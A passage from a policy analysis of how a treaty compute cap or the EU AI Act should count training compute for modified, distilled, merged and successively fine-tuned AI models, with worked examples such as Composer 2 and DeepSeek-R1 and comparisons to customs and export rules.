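| 9×10^24 | 3.1×10^24 | 34% | 1.21×10^25 | Yes | The modifier |
| 3×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 67% | 5×10^24 | Yes | Nobody, as the total is below 10^25 |
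| 3×10^25 | 2×10^24 | 7% | 3.2×10^25 | No | The original developer, for the base model only |
| 3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 37% | 4.1×10^25 | Yes | Both, each for its own model |

If State A's developer had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission as soon as it could foresee passing 10^25, possibly before the run began. When a different company does the same training on the same chips, no one has to notify the Commission.

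A small modification of a model that already has systemic risk is less worrying. The Commission argues that an original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones and include them in its risk assessment. State A's developer has no such duty because its own model is below the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the risks of the modified model, even though the Act presumes it to be among the most advanced.

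The Commission could try to close the gap without changing the text of its guidelines. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the underlying test considers whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a modification which takes a model over the Act's own threshold for systemic risk changes that risk by definition. State B's developer would answer that a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP is barely more capable than one at 9×10^24. It would add that the Commission has publicly told modifiers they become providers in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute.

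State B's developer has the better argument as long as the Commission keeps that wording. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, even below 10^25 FLOP, but this helps little because the resulting duties still need a provider to carry them out.

A short amendment would solve the problem by treating a modifier as a provider if it either adds more than a third of the original model's training compute or takes the total past 10^25 FLOP. The second condition would need a minimum, such as 10^23 FLOP of added compute, to exempt a hobbyist who briefly fine-tunes a model just below the threshold. Without an amendment, the gap exists only for base models trained with between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to anything smaller does not reach the threshold.

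The market-exclusion clause closes the gap in one case. If State A's developer has excluded the EU, and State B's developer sells Europeans an app that contains the modified model, State B's developer is the provider even though it added only 22 percent of the original training compute. It would then have to notify the Commission of a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP in total.

### Composer 2

The clearest public example of a modification above one third is Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention at launch that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported.

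In a post on 20 March, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the total compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to Digital Applied. By that estimate, Cursor added about three times the base model's compute, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a scale that makes the claim believable. Cursor first continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset made up mostly of code. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model worked through simulated programming sessions. Cursor updated all the model's parameters, whereas Harvey trained only a small add-on to make Tenet.

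The total in FLOP can only be estimated roughly. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used for K2. Six times the product of these figures is about 5.9×10^24 FLOP. Cursor's training, at three times that, would be 1.8×10^25, bringing the finished model's total to about 2.3×10^25. Cursor could have done its share in sixty days with about 3,400 chips, if each managed 10^15 useful operations per second. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, so the true base may be larger.

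Robinson, writing on social media, may also have measured compute differently from the Commission, perhaps in chip-hours or money. The Annex defines compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, which would include Kimi K2.5 if it really took 5.9×10^24 FLOP to train. For these models, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts towards the one-third test. In Cursor's reinforcement learning, one group of machines generated the attempts and another updated the weights. The Commission could reasonably count the compute used to generate the attempts, since the updates depend on them, but the guidelines do not mention it.

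Even the narrow reading would probably leave Cursor above the one-third threshold. If Moonshot's total stayed the same, the reading would have to exclude eight ninths of Cursor's added compute to bring the ratio down to a third. The 30 percent error that the Commission allows in compute estimates would not change this result.

Cursor would therefore be the provider of Composer 2 if it sells its editor to Europeans. Moonshot would not share that role, because Cursor was not working on its behalf. Moonshot, quoted in Willison (2026), described an authorised commercial partnership in which Cursor used Kimi K2.5 on servers run by Fireworks, which also worked on Tenet. Fireworks was apparently supplying a service to Cursor, which chose the data and the training, though the use of Fireworks' servers might raise a question about who controlled the weights.

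On these estimates, Cursor would also have had to notify the Commission, since the finished model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Cursor could argue that a programming model does not match the most advanced general models. The Commission allows such arguments, but the company has to prove its case, and its duties continue during the review.

Cursor has since added more compute to the same base model to make Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. According to Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounts for 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute. The added compute would then be 5.7 times the base model's, for a total of about 3.9×10^25 FLOP.

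In July 2025 the Commission wrote that few modifications might meet its criterion at the time and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later, Composer 2 exceeded it by a wide margin. Most modifications still fall below the threshold. For example, if Kimi K3 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, the figure ChinaTalk gives for the largest Chinese training runs, Tenet's estimated 8×10^23 FLOP is only 4 percent of the compute used to train its base model. But among the very large models that a cap would concern, one company has apparently exceeded the threshold twice.

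### Duties without a ledger

The one-third rule determines which company must write documents, assess risks and answer the Commission's questions. It does not assign compute to any state. Cursor may train a model with any number of FLOP and sell it in Europe if it carries out a provider's duties. If it does not, the Commission can fine Cursor but has no claim against the United States, and China has no obligation for the compute that Moonshot used.

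The rule also does not cover models that are never placed on the EU market. If State B's developer added 10^26 FLOP of training to State A's weights and sold the result only at home, the Commission would have no power over it. The same is true of a model that a foreign ministry trains for its own use. A cap meant to limit dangerous models would have to cover both kinds of model.

Under a treaty with a cap of 10^25, Composer 2 would put the United States over the limit whether it counted the 1.8×10^25 that Cursor added or the full 2.3×10^25. State B is the harder case. If the treaty copied the European threshold, any added compute below a third would go uncounted, so State B's run would be missed even though it produced a model over the cap. The Commission set the threshold high to spare small companies paperwork, and when it misses a provider, it loses some documentation. The treaty's drafters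 would do better to copy the Annex's sentence on inherited weights, which gives the right total for State B's model, and to choose a much smaller exemption.

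## Other tests of when a modified model is a new one

A treaty with a smaller exemption than the European one would still measure a modification by its compute. That makes sense only if runs that use more compute change a model more. Recent training runs suggest that compute is only loosely related to how much a model changes, and several researchers have proposed other measures.

### How much a little compute can change

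In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek made it mainly by reinforcement learning on an earlier base model, V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put R1's reasoning stage at roughly 6×10^23 FLOP, or 18 percent of that. The share may be lower, since DeepSeek reported that R1's training cost $294,000, around 5 percent of the roughly $5.6 million it reported for V3.

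On either figure, the modification used well below a third of the base model's compute, and a 15 percent threshold would fall between the two figures. Yet in DeepSeek's tests on a 2024 American mathematics competition exam, V3 scored 39 percent and R1 scored 80 percent. By the scaling formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 18 percent more compute should cut a model's error on unseen text by only about 2.5 percent. R1's training concentrated more on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer.

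Pistillo and Villalobos chart older cases of the same kind. The Bloomz and Flan model families had extra training in following instructions, and the Minerva family had extra training in mathematics. In every case, the extra training used less than 10 percent as much compute as the original training but could still have a large effect, particularly on narrow tasks.

Reinforcement learning seems to improve models less per FLOP as companies do more of it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare it with inference compute, the compute a model uses while it answers. Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. If a company's first reinforcement-learning stage used 0.1 percent of the base model's compute, a stage 10,000 times larger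 would use ten times the base model's compute. The early increases were feasible because companies started from so little. If Ord is right, an exemption for the first 15 or 33 percent covers the stretch in which each FLOP improves the model most.

Ord's comparison also suggests that a company could get round any cap on training by leaving the weights unchanged and letting the model compute for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, within certain limits. No test for modified models would catch this, because nobody has modified the model.

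Compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written after the release of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, described laboratories' spending on it as generally small compared with pre-training. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, leading companies in the same period stopped scaling up pre-training and applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to models they already had. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest total training runs in perhaps a year, and its growth would then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

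Cursor's models fit that projection. According to Digital Applied, Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the pre-trained model behind Composer 1, and post-training took more compute than pre-training. If both claims hold, reinforcement learning for Composer 1 probably used at least a twentieth of the pre-training compute. Two modifications of the same base model could therefore fall on opposite sides of a percentage threshold.

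Nobody has the data to set such a line well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes systematic sweeps over pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute as prohibitively expensive for the largest language models. The paper instead studies small chess-playing models, because training many of them with different mixtures of the two kinds of compute was affordable. These results may not carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3.

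Small modifications can also weaken a model's safeguards.

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how capable outsiders might make it by modifying it. In 2025 OpenAI did this by training copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copies remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and below the "High" level in the company's safety framework. This is useful evidence about gpt-oss, but a later modifier may have better methods than OpenAI used.

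### Measuring behaviour directly

The most direct alternative is to test the model before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) set out a way to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They are outside experts and do not speak for the Commission. They see no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, so they judge by how far its behaviour has moved from the original's.

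One of their measures uses **capability profiles**. Testers give a model a level in each of four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They do the same for the modified model and add up the differences:

distance = Σ |original level − modified level|

Suppose a base model has level 3 in every area. Continued pre-training that raises each area by half a level puts the new model at a distance of 2 from the original. Reinforcement learning that raises only quantitative reasoning, by two levels, also produces a distance of 2. An alternative measure takes the largest single difference, which would be 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. A developer that improves a model in ten small steps ends at the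 same distance from the original as one that makes the same improvement in one step.

The sum is a flawed measure for a compute cap because it ignores the direction of the change. A developer who shrinks a model to fit on a laptop, and makes it worse at everything, might produce a "new" model by this measure, though a cap has no reason to cover it. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills is much harder than removing them, so equal distances can reflect very unequal amounts of work. Drafters who borrowed the measure should count only the gains.

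Their other measure compares **answers to individual questions**. The testers put the same multiple-choice questions to both models and calculate how often they agree, beyond what chance would produce. The measure, called CAPA, is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right would agree on about 65 percent of them. If a base model and its modification have that accuracy but agree on 90 percent, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, which gives more information than the chosen answers alone.

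The two measures can give different results. A modified model may score as well as before but get different questions right, which lowers κ and leaves the profile unchanged. Or it may answer every easy question as before and improve sharply on the next level of difficulty, which changes the profile but barely affects κ.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act concerns general abilities and because the results of question-by-question comparison depend heavily on which questions are asked. They accept that profiles will miss models that improve at only a few tasks. Profiles could therefore miss Tenet, whose gains may be confined to legal work.

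They set no threshold for either measure, because they regard it as a policy choice that needs data they did not have. They also do not settle how testing would work in practice, though they expect it to be "moderately burdensome". Timing is a greater difficulty for a treaty, because a government has to decide whether to allow a run before it starts, when the modified model does not yet exist and cannot be tested.

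### Predicting the change instead

A regulator could instead predict the change in behaviour from something it can measure in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and technical measures such as the number of parameters changed. None of these works for every modification. Quantisation can change a model's behaviour with practically no money, compute or data. A low-rank add-on like Tenet's needs less compute than retraining all the weights, so the same number of FLOP can produce different amounts of change.

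They therefore propose experiments on each popular method separately:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the method, such as compute or the number of bits.
2. Apply the method to several models while varying those quantities.
3. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
4. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, convert a threshold for behaviour into a threshold for compute or data.

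The worked example applies 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit quantisation to three language models, the largest of which has about 7 billion parameters. Repeated training runs are affordable at that size, but a cap would concern models more than a hundred times larger. Repeated runs would cost far too much for those models, so regulators would have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also question the Commission's view that original providers can foresee the effects of modifications below one third. They know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. If a releasing state asks its developers to leave a margin for later modifications, the developers can therefore only make an informed guess at how large it should be.

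### Compute plus consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), Hacker and Holweg reject compute as the only test because a small training run can greatly change a model's risks. They also reject testing every modification in full because small firms could not afford it. As a compromise, they propose that a modifier becomes a provider if it passes the one-third threshold or if a structured review finds that the modification brings major new risks. In either case, the modifier can avoid becoming a provider if it has extensive evidence to the contrary.

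Hacker and Holweg borrow the review from engineering, where companies list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. A modifier that trains a model on well-curated industrial data would usually pass. A modifier that trains it on news reports about named people might not, because the model could start generating claims that those people committed crimes. Hacker and Holweg concede that the one-third threshold may look too high by itself, and they defend it only in combination with the review.

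Their test covers more than training. A company that connects an unmodified model to a nuclear regulator's documents could become a provider under it, although no weights have changed. This suits a law about risk but not a compute ledger, because there is no training compute to record. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface. Treaty drafters could use this boundary. Connecting documents changes the system, while Tenet's add-on presumably belongs to the model because it consists of trained parameters.

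The Commission's consultation draft, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, contained a condition that does not appear in the final guidelines. A modifier would also have become a provider of a systemic-risk model if its modification brought the combined compute of the original training and the modification above 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They supported this condition because companies could otherwise escape the duties by dividing the work among themselves. It would have covered State B's developer, whose model reaches 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

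### Choosing which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues consider how regulators with limited staff could cover the few risky modifiers and leave everyone else alone. They look for criteria that are good proxies for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. None of the many criteria they list meets all four conditions. Their assessments of the most relevant criteria are below.

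| Criterion | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used on the modification | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes that raise risk; a developer can stop just below the line |
| Amount of training data | Finer-grained than the type of modification | Has the same gaps as compute |
| Type of training data | Targets the runs more likely to raise certain risks | Hard to classify |
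| Cost | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; the line is somewhat arbitrary |
| Improvement in capability | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Needs testing, and only after the modification |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Reduces improvement to a single number | Hard to measure and interpret, and only after the modification |

The last criterion would suit a ledger because it converts a change in behaviour into FLOP. Testers would estimate how much extra ordinary training would have produced the same improvement, and the state would enter that figure instead of the compute used for the modification. But the estimate depends on the benchmark. R1's gain would be very large on a mathematics exam and much smaller on a test of general knowledge, so two states could justify very different entries for the same model.

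Williams and colleagues tentatively propose combining several criteria. A modifier could be regulated only if the original model already was. It would then have duties if it had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reason to think that the risk had become unacceptable. Such reasons would include a warning from the original developer, a marked gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of substantial compute in the modification. Modifiers in scope would have to register, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

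They suggest initially setting a "substantial" amount of compute at a high figure, such as 10 percent of the threshold at which original developers come under regulation. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be 10^24, and State B's developer added twice as much. Because the amount is fixed, the same run on a base model of 3×10^25 would also count, although it would fall short of both the 15 percent and one-third tests. State B's developer would still fall outside the full proposal, because State A's model, at 9×10^24, was never regulated.

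### American thresholds

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 had the same gap, since it covered fine-tuning only when the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its threshold for modifications was fixed at 3×10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the compute used to train a model that had just qualified, but 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much. The bill treated a copy fine-tuned with less compute than this threshold as a "covered model derivative", the same category as an unmodified copy or one combined with other software.

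The bill's additional cost test, a minimum of $10 million, would have become easier to avoid as the price of compute fell. At MIRI's estimate of that price, 3×10^25 operations cost about $30 million. Once the price had fallen by two thirds, a company could have made the same modification without creating a new covered model. The bill left it to a state agency to revise the threshold from 2027. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom said the central question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

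California's Senate Bill 53, adopted in 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the separate one for modifications. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This resembles a whole-history rule, but the definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the developer itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. If the figures for State A and State B were ten times larger, the finished model would have taken 1.1×10^26 operations in total, but neither company would clearly be its frontier developer.

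President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, was vaguer still. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos could not tell from the text whether fine-tuning counted toward that threshold.

### What a foreign inspector could apply

Which tests are practical depends on what evidence is available. A domestic regulator can order a company to hand over its model, data and engineers' notes, but another state's inspector may have only chip records and whatever the developer has published.

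| Test | Simplicity | Easiest way to game it | Can a foreign inspector apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of added compute | Simple | Stop just below the line | Yes, from chip records |
| Added compute as a share of the base | Simple if the base total is known | Start from a larger base model, which raises the allowance | Yes, if the base total is reliable |
| Total compute over the model's history | Simple if the base total is known | Understate the base | Yes, on the same condition |
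| Capability profile | Moderate | Train the model to do badly on the tests | Only with access to both models |
| Answer-by-answer similarity | Moderate | Preserve the old answers to likely test questions | Only with access to both models |
| Compute plus review of consequences | Needs judgement | Write a favourable review | The compute half only |

A ledger between states can use the first three tests. They give a number in FLOP that a government can estimate before a run starts, and two inspectors working from the same records and counting rules should reach similar results. Their weakness, which R1 exposed, is that a run can change a model a great deal without using much compute. A lower threshold reduces this problem but cannot remove it, and at some point the paperwork for harmless runs would outweigh the benefit.

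Tests of behaviour are better suited to national regulators, although open weights make an exception possible. If the modifier publishes its weights, any government can download both the base and modified models and run the same tests on them without asking permission, using the base model as a control. Hacker and Holweg make a similar point about domestic law, where a retained copy of the base model helps to establish whether a harmful answer came from the original or the modification.

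A treaty's agency could use such tests as a reason to look more closely. Suppose State B declared that it had added 10^22 FLOP, and the published model outperformed its base in all four areas of the capability profile. The agency would have grounds to ask for the chip records, but it could not conclude from the scores alone that State B had lied, because good data and a clever method might explain the improvement.

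For models on private servers, the tests depend on the cooperation of the state with jurisdiction over the modifier. American officials could require Harvey to let them compare Tenet with Kimi K3. Chinese officials could download K3 but would have to rely on what the US government reported about Tenet, unless the treaty gave inspectors access to the modified weights. States are likely to resist such access more strongly than a count of chips and hours, since the weights are what the company sells.

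## Splitting training among modifiers in several countries

The tests described so far compare one modified model with one base model, but several developers can modify a published model in turn. State B's developer can publish its modified model, a developer in State C can train that model further, and others can continue for as long as each developer publishes its weights.

Suppose the cap is again 10^25 FLOP, and developers in States A, B and C train the same model one after another, each using 9×10^24 FLOP. Together they use 2.7×10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the cap. The charging rule determines how much compute each state enters in its ledger.

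| Rule | State A | State B | State C | Over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 9×10^24 | 9×10^24 | 9×10^24 | Nobody |
| Whole history | 9×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 | 2.7×10^25 | B and C |
| Releasing state (first publisher answers) | 2.7×10^25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Releasing state (latest publisher answers) | 1.8×10^25 | 9×10^24 | 0 | A |

Under the added-compute rule, each new state can add almost 10^25 to the model's total, so ten states could make a model of nearly 10^26 without a breach. Under the releasing-state rule, State A is responsible even though its developer stayed below the cap, and State C is not. If the latest publisher's state is responsible, State B is not, even though its developer published a model that was already far over the cap.

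The whole-history rule gives the right total for each model and would stop the chain at State B. But State C can apply the rule only if it knows what the developers in both earlier states did.

### Chains of small changes

An exemption for changes below a third wouldn't have applied to that chain, because each addition was too large. With smaller steps it fails badly. The European Commission compares a modification with "the original model" but doesn't explain which model that is when somebody else has already modified the weights. If it is the immediate parent, the allowance grows with every step:

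total after n steps = original compute × (4/3)^n

If it is the first model in the chain, the allowance stays the same size, but each modifier gets a new one:

total after n steps = original compute × (1 + n/3)

The table starts from State A's 9×10^24 and shows the largest total that exempt modifications could reach. In the last column, all the modifiers share a single allowance.

| Modifications | Compared with the parent | Compared with the first model | Added up since the first model |
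|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| 4 | 2.8×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| 8 | 9.0×10^25 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |

If each modifier compares its added compute only with the parent model's, eight successive modifications could multiply the total by about ten. The sixth modifier alone could add 1.26×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the cap, and still be exempt. A 15 percent threshold would slow the growth, but eight modifications could still triple the total.

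The Commission's reasoning favours comparing each modification with the first model. It made the threshold relative to allow for differences in model size, but size usually stays the same when a model is modified repeatedly. The first outside modifier of Inkling could add 15 trillion tokens without becoming a provider. If the comparison were with the immediate parent, the next modifier could add 20 trillion, although the model would be no larger. For models above 10^25 FLOP, however, the guidelines include the compute behind inherited weights in a model's training compute. That is the right way to compare a model with a cap, but it also raises the amount the next modifier can add.

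Orrick points out that the guidelines do not say whether successive changes count together toward the one-third threshold even when one company makes them all, and it advises companies to keep a running count. If State B's developer added 2×10^24 FLOP in March and the same again in September, each run would be 22 percent of State A's compute, below the threshold, but the two together would be 44 percent, above it.

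Long chains of very large runs are probably rare. Harvey and Cursor apparently sell access to Tenet and Composer 2 without publishing the weights, so nobody else can continue the training. Under a cap, though, a developer that had used up its allowance could gain from publishing a model for others to continue training.

### Data instead of weights

When developers modify a model several times in succession, someone could still add up the total compute. But distillation resets the count to zero each time, because the new model inherits no weights.

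The Annex to the European Commission's guidelines excludes the teacher's training compute from a student model's total. It also excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Suppose a developer in State A trains a teacher with 9×10^24 FLOP, uses another 3×10^24 to generate answers, and publishes them. A developer in State B then trains a new model on the answers with 6×10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 6×10^24, though the three stages together took 1.8×10^25. The 3×10^24 used to generate the answers counts toward neither model's total, because State A's model was not trained on the answers and State B's developer may exclude that compute.

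This gap could widen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that generating high-quality synthetic data will come to use most of the compute in training, leaving only a small fraction for weight updates. If a developer used nine tenths of a project's 10^25 FLOP to generate data and then published it, the next developer could train on that data and report 10^24 FLOP.

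The arithmetic overstates the danger, because a student acquires some of the teacher's abilities rather than its FLOP. The compute this saves varies widely between experiments, but a model can still benefit from far more compute than its total includes.

No state can close this gap alone. State B could order its developers to count the compute used to produce public data, but only State A's developer knows the figure, and State B has no authority over that company. A developer in State C could train on the same data and leave that compute out of its reported total, so State B's rule would mainly move the work abroad. State A could require its developers to publish the figure with the data, but that would achieve little if other states ignored the figure.

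Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. This works better for a law that imposes duties than for a cap. Once a cap is in force, no new teacher can lawfully exceed it, so the rule would reach only students of older models and of models from outside the treaty. In the example, both models are below 10^25, so the rule would not apply.

They also describe model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. They put the compute saved at 20 to 76 percent. An enlarged model could therefore perform like one trained from scratch with more compute, even if every developer in the chain had reported honestly.

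### Adding up every change since the first model

The simplest way to handle a chain of modifiers is to have them all share a single compute allowance. Pistillo and Villalobos word their 15 percent test to cover changes "in one instance or in the aggregate", which could include changes made by several developers as well as by one.

When developers in several countries modify a model in turn, the burden falls on the last one. Suppose State B's developer adds 9×10^23 FLOP to State A's model, or 10 percent of the original compute. The total is 9.9×10^24, just below the cap. State C's developer then adds 5×10^23, which is less than 6 percent of the original. Together the changes come to 15.6 percent of the original, so they count, and the total of 1.04×10^25 puts State C over the cap, even though its developer's run was the smaller of the two. If State B's developer never mentioned its own training,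 State C's developer would have calculated a total of 9.5×10^24 and believed that it was complying.

The sum must follow one line of descent, or it would charge a small company for the work of thousands of strangers.

Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, and the European Commission counts the training compute of both. If States B and C each use 2×10^24 FLOP to train State A's model further, and a developer in State D averages the results, adding the two totals gives 2.2×10^25. That counts State A's training twice, and the correct figure is 1.3×10^25. Aguirre's definition avoids this error by counting each computation behind a model once. State D's developer has made a model over the cap with almost no compute and arguably no training run, so a treaty that limits only training runs would not cover it.

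### Treating partners as one developer

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership. If companies in States A, B and C had agreed to train a model in turns, all 2.7×10^25 FLOP would count as one project, even if they passed the model along as published weights.

Without a formal agreement, the later companies would start their compute counts from zero. Casper and colleagues exempt the compute used to make open resources that a developer obtains for free. They argue that records of where such resources came from are often inconsistent, and that everyone already has the abilities these resources provide. The second argument is weaker for a chain, because each published model raises the level of ability that the next developer gets for free. The exemption does not cover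 a developer's own recent open releases, for example those from the six months before the new project began. Their paper is about accounting in domestic law and leaves open what regulators should do when someone further trains an open model that has already passed a threshold.

The term "formal partnership" also needs a careful definition. Moonshot called its arrangement with Cursor an authorised commercial partnership, but a licence and a hosting contract do not show that the two companies planned Composer 2 together. If any contract made two companies count as one developer, a cautious modifier would avoid contact with the original developer and download the weights instead. Governments would then lose one of their best sources of information about who trained what.

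### A limit on each later run

An absolute limit on post-training doesn't depend on a model's training history, but such limits are rare in treaty drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify compute thresholds, and only one, by Scher and colleagues, bans post-training above a specific amount of compute.

Their limit is a tenth of their cap on new models. For a cap of 10^25, the same proportion would allow 10^24 per run. Eight runs would take State A's model to 1.7×10^25, compared with 9×10^25 when each modifier may add a third of the parent's compute. The chain can still cross the cap, but each run adds at most 10^24, and inspectors have a chance to notice each one.

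This limit is the fairest remedy for an innocent modifier that can't find out what was done to the model earlier, because the modifier has to know only its own compute. But like MIRI's draft, it also blocks modifications whose total compute would be well below the cap. Moonshot's continued pre-training of Kimi K2, for example, used about 2.9×10^24 FLOP, almost three times what an outside company would be allowed.

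### A total that travels with the model

States could instead require every developer to publish a model's cumulative FLOP with its weights. The next developer would add its own compute and publish the new figure. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that describe each activity, how it relied on open resources, and how the developer calculated the compute. With such a report, State C's developer would have seen the 9×10^23 FLOP from State B and could have chosen a smaller run.

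Small errors matter more when developers pass totals on. European notifications give compute to two significant figures, so 9.0×10^24 plus 4×10^22 is still reported as 9.0×10^24. If each developer passed on the rounded total, repeated small additions would disappear. Developers should therefore pass on the unrounded total. A reporting floor of 10^22 is much safer than rounding, because a hundred modifiers in a row would each have to add the full 10^22 to add 10^24 unreported.

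Estimation is the bigger problem. The European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30 percent, so a model reported at 9×10^24 operations might have taken 1.17×10^25. The percentage error need not grow along the chain, because if each figure is at most 30 percent too low, so is their sum. But a model close to the cap needs a tighter margin than the European rules require.

The licence could require each modifier to pass on the total compute figure. According to Orrick, the AI Act does not require modifiers to inform the original provider, and contractual duties may endanger the exemptions for free and open-source models. A duty to keep a compute figure beside the copyright notice looks similar to the attribution requirements that the Commission already allows, though the guidelines do not mention such a duty.

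A modifier can exceed a compute limit in good faith if the reported total for its base model is wrong. If State B's developer reports 5×10^24 for a model that took 9×10^24, State C's developer may add 2×10^24 and believe the total is 7×10^24. A fair treaty would let a modifier rely on a published total unless it had reason to doubt the figure. The corrected total would be 1.1×10^25, and nobody could lawfully train that model further, but State B would be responsible for the error. Where no total exists, the modifier would have to obtain an estimate or choose another base model. That would favour large developers with complete records over small ones whose models were just as legal.

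### Clauses against deliberate splitting

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct that saves money by following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover. Yew and colleagues say developers could respond to the AI Act by distilling models to fall below 10^25 FLOP, or by spreading training across many devices until the total is hard to measure. They want technical standards for counting FLOP in decentralised training.

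An anti-avoidance clause applies to arrangements based on their purpose, so it can cover ones that the drafters did not foresee. Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft includes one for hardware, which bars states from breaking up or reassigning chips so that a cluster no longer meets the definition that triggers monitoring. Their article on training has no equivalent. Drafters could add a clause in which states promise not to divide a model's training among developers or countries to keep it below a limit, and to forbid companies from doing so. Payments between developers, shared staff or a written plan would be evidence of that purpose.

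Purpose is hard to prove, so the treaty might presume it in some cases, as the same draft already presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A presumption that companies split training to avoid a limit would be reasonable for companies with common owners, but unfair if applied to everyone who further trains a model soon after its release. Harvey, for example, introduced Tenet within about a month of K3's publication, and nothing suggests that it was helping Moonshot to avoid a limit.

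The main drawback of such a clause for honest modifiers is uncertainty, because they can't calculate in advance whether an inspector will find their timing suspicious. The clause also doesn't address unplanned chains of modification. Three companies that have never dealt with one another can each add compute to the same published model and together exceed the cap without intending to, which only a count of the compute used over the model's whole history will show.

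## Rules from other fields for goods altered in a second country

Customs rules have long determined where a shirt comes from when one country wove the cloth and another sewed it. Export rules for sensitive technology, uranium and satellites determine how long the exporting government stays involved after a foreign buyer alters or resells them. Nobody wrote these rules for model weights, but drafters of a cap could borrow from all of them. The rules give quite different answers when applied to State A and State B.

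### Customs: the last substantial transformation

Customs law gives every product a country of origin, which affects the duty an importer pays and whether restrictions on a particular country apply. In the World Trade Organization's 1994 *Agreement on Rules of Origin*, members agreed to work towards a common principle that a product made in several countries comes from the one where "the last substantial transformation" took place. Under this principle, a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Chinese cloth is Vietnamese if the sewing counts as a substantial transformation.

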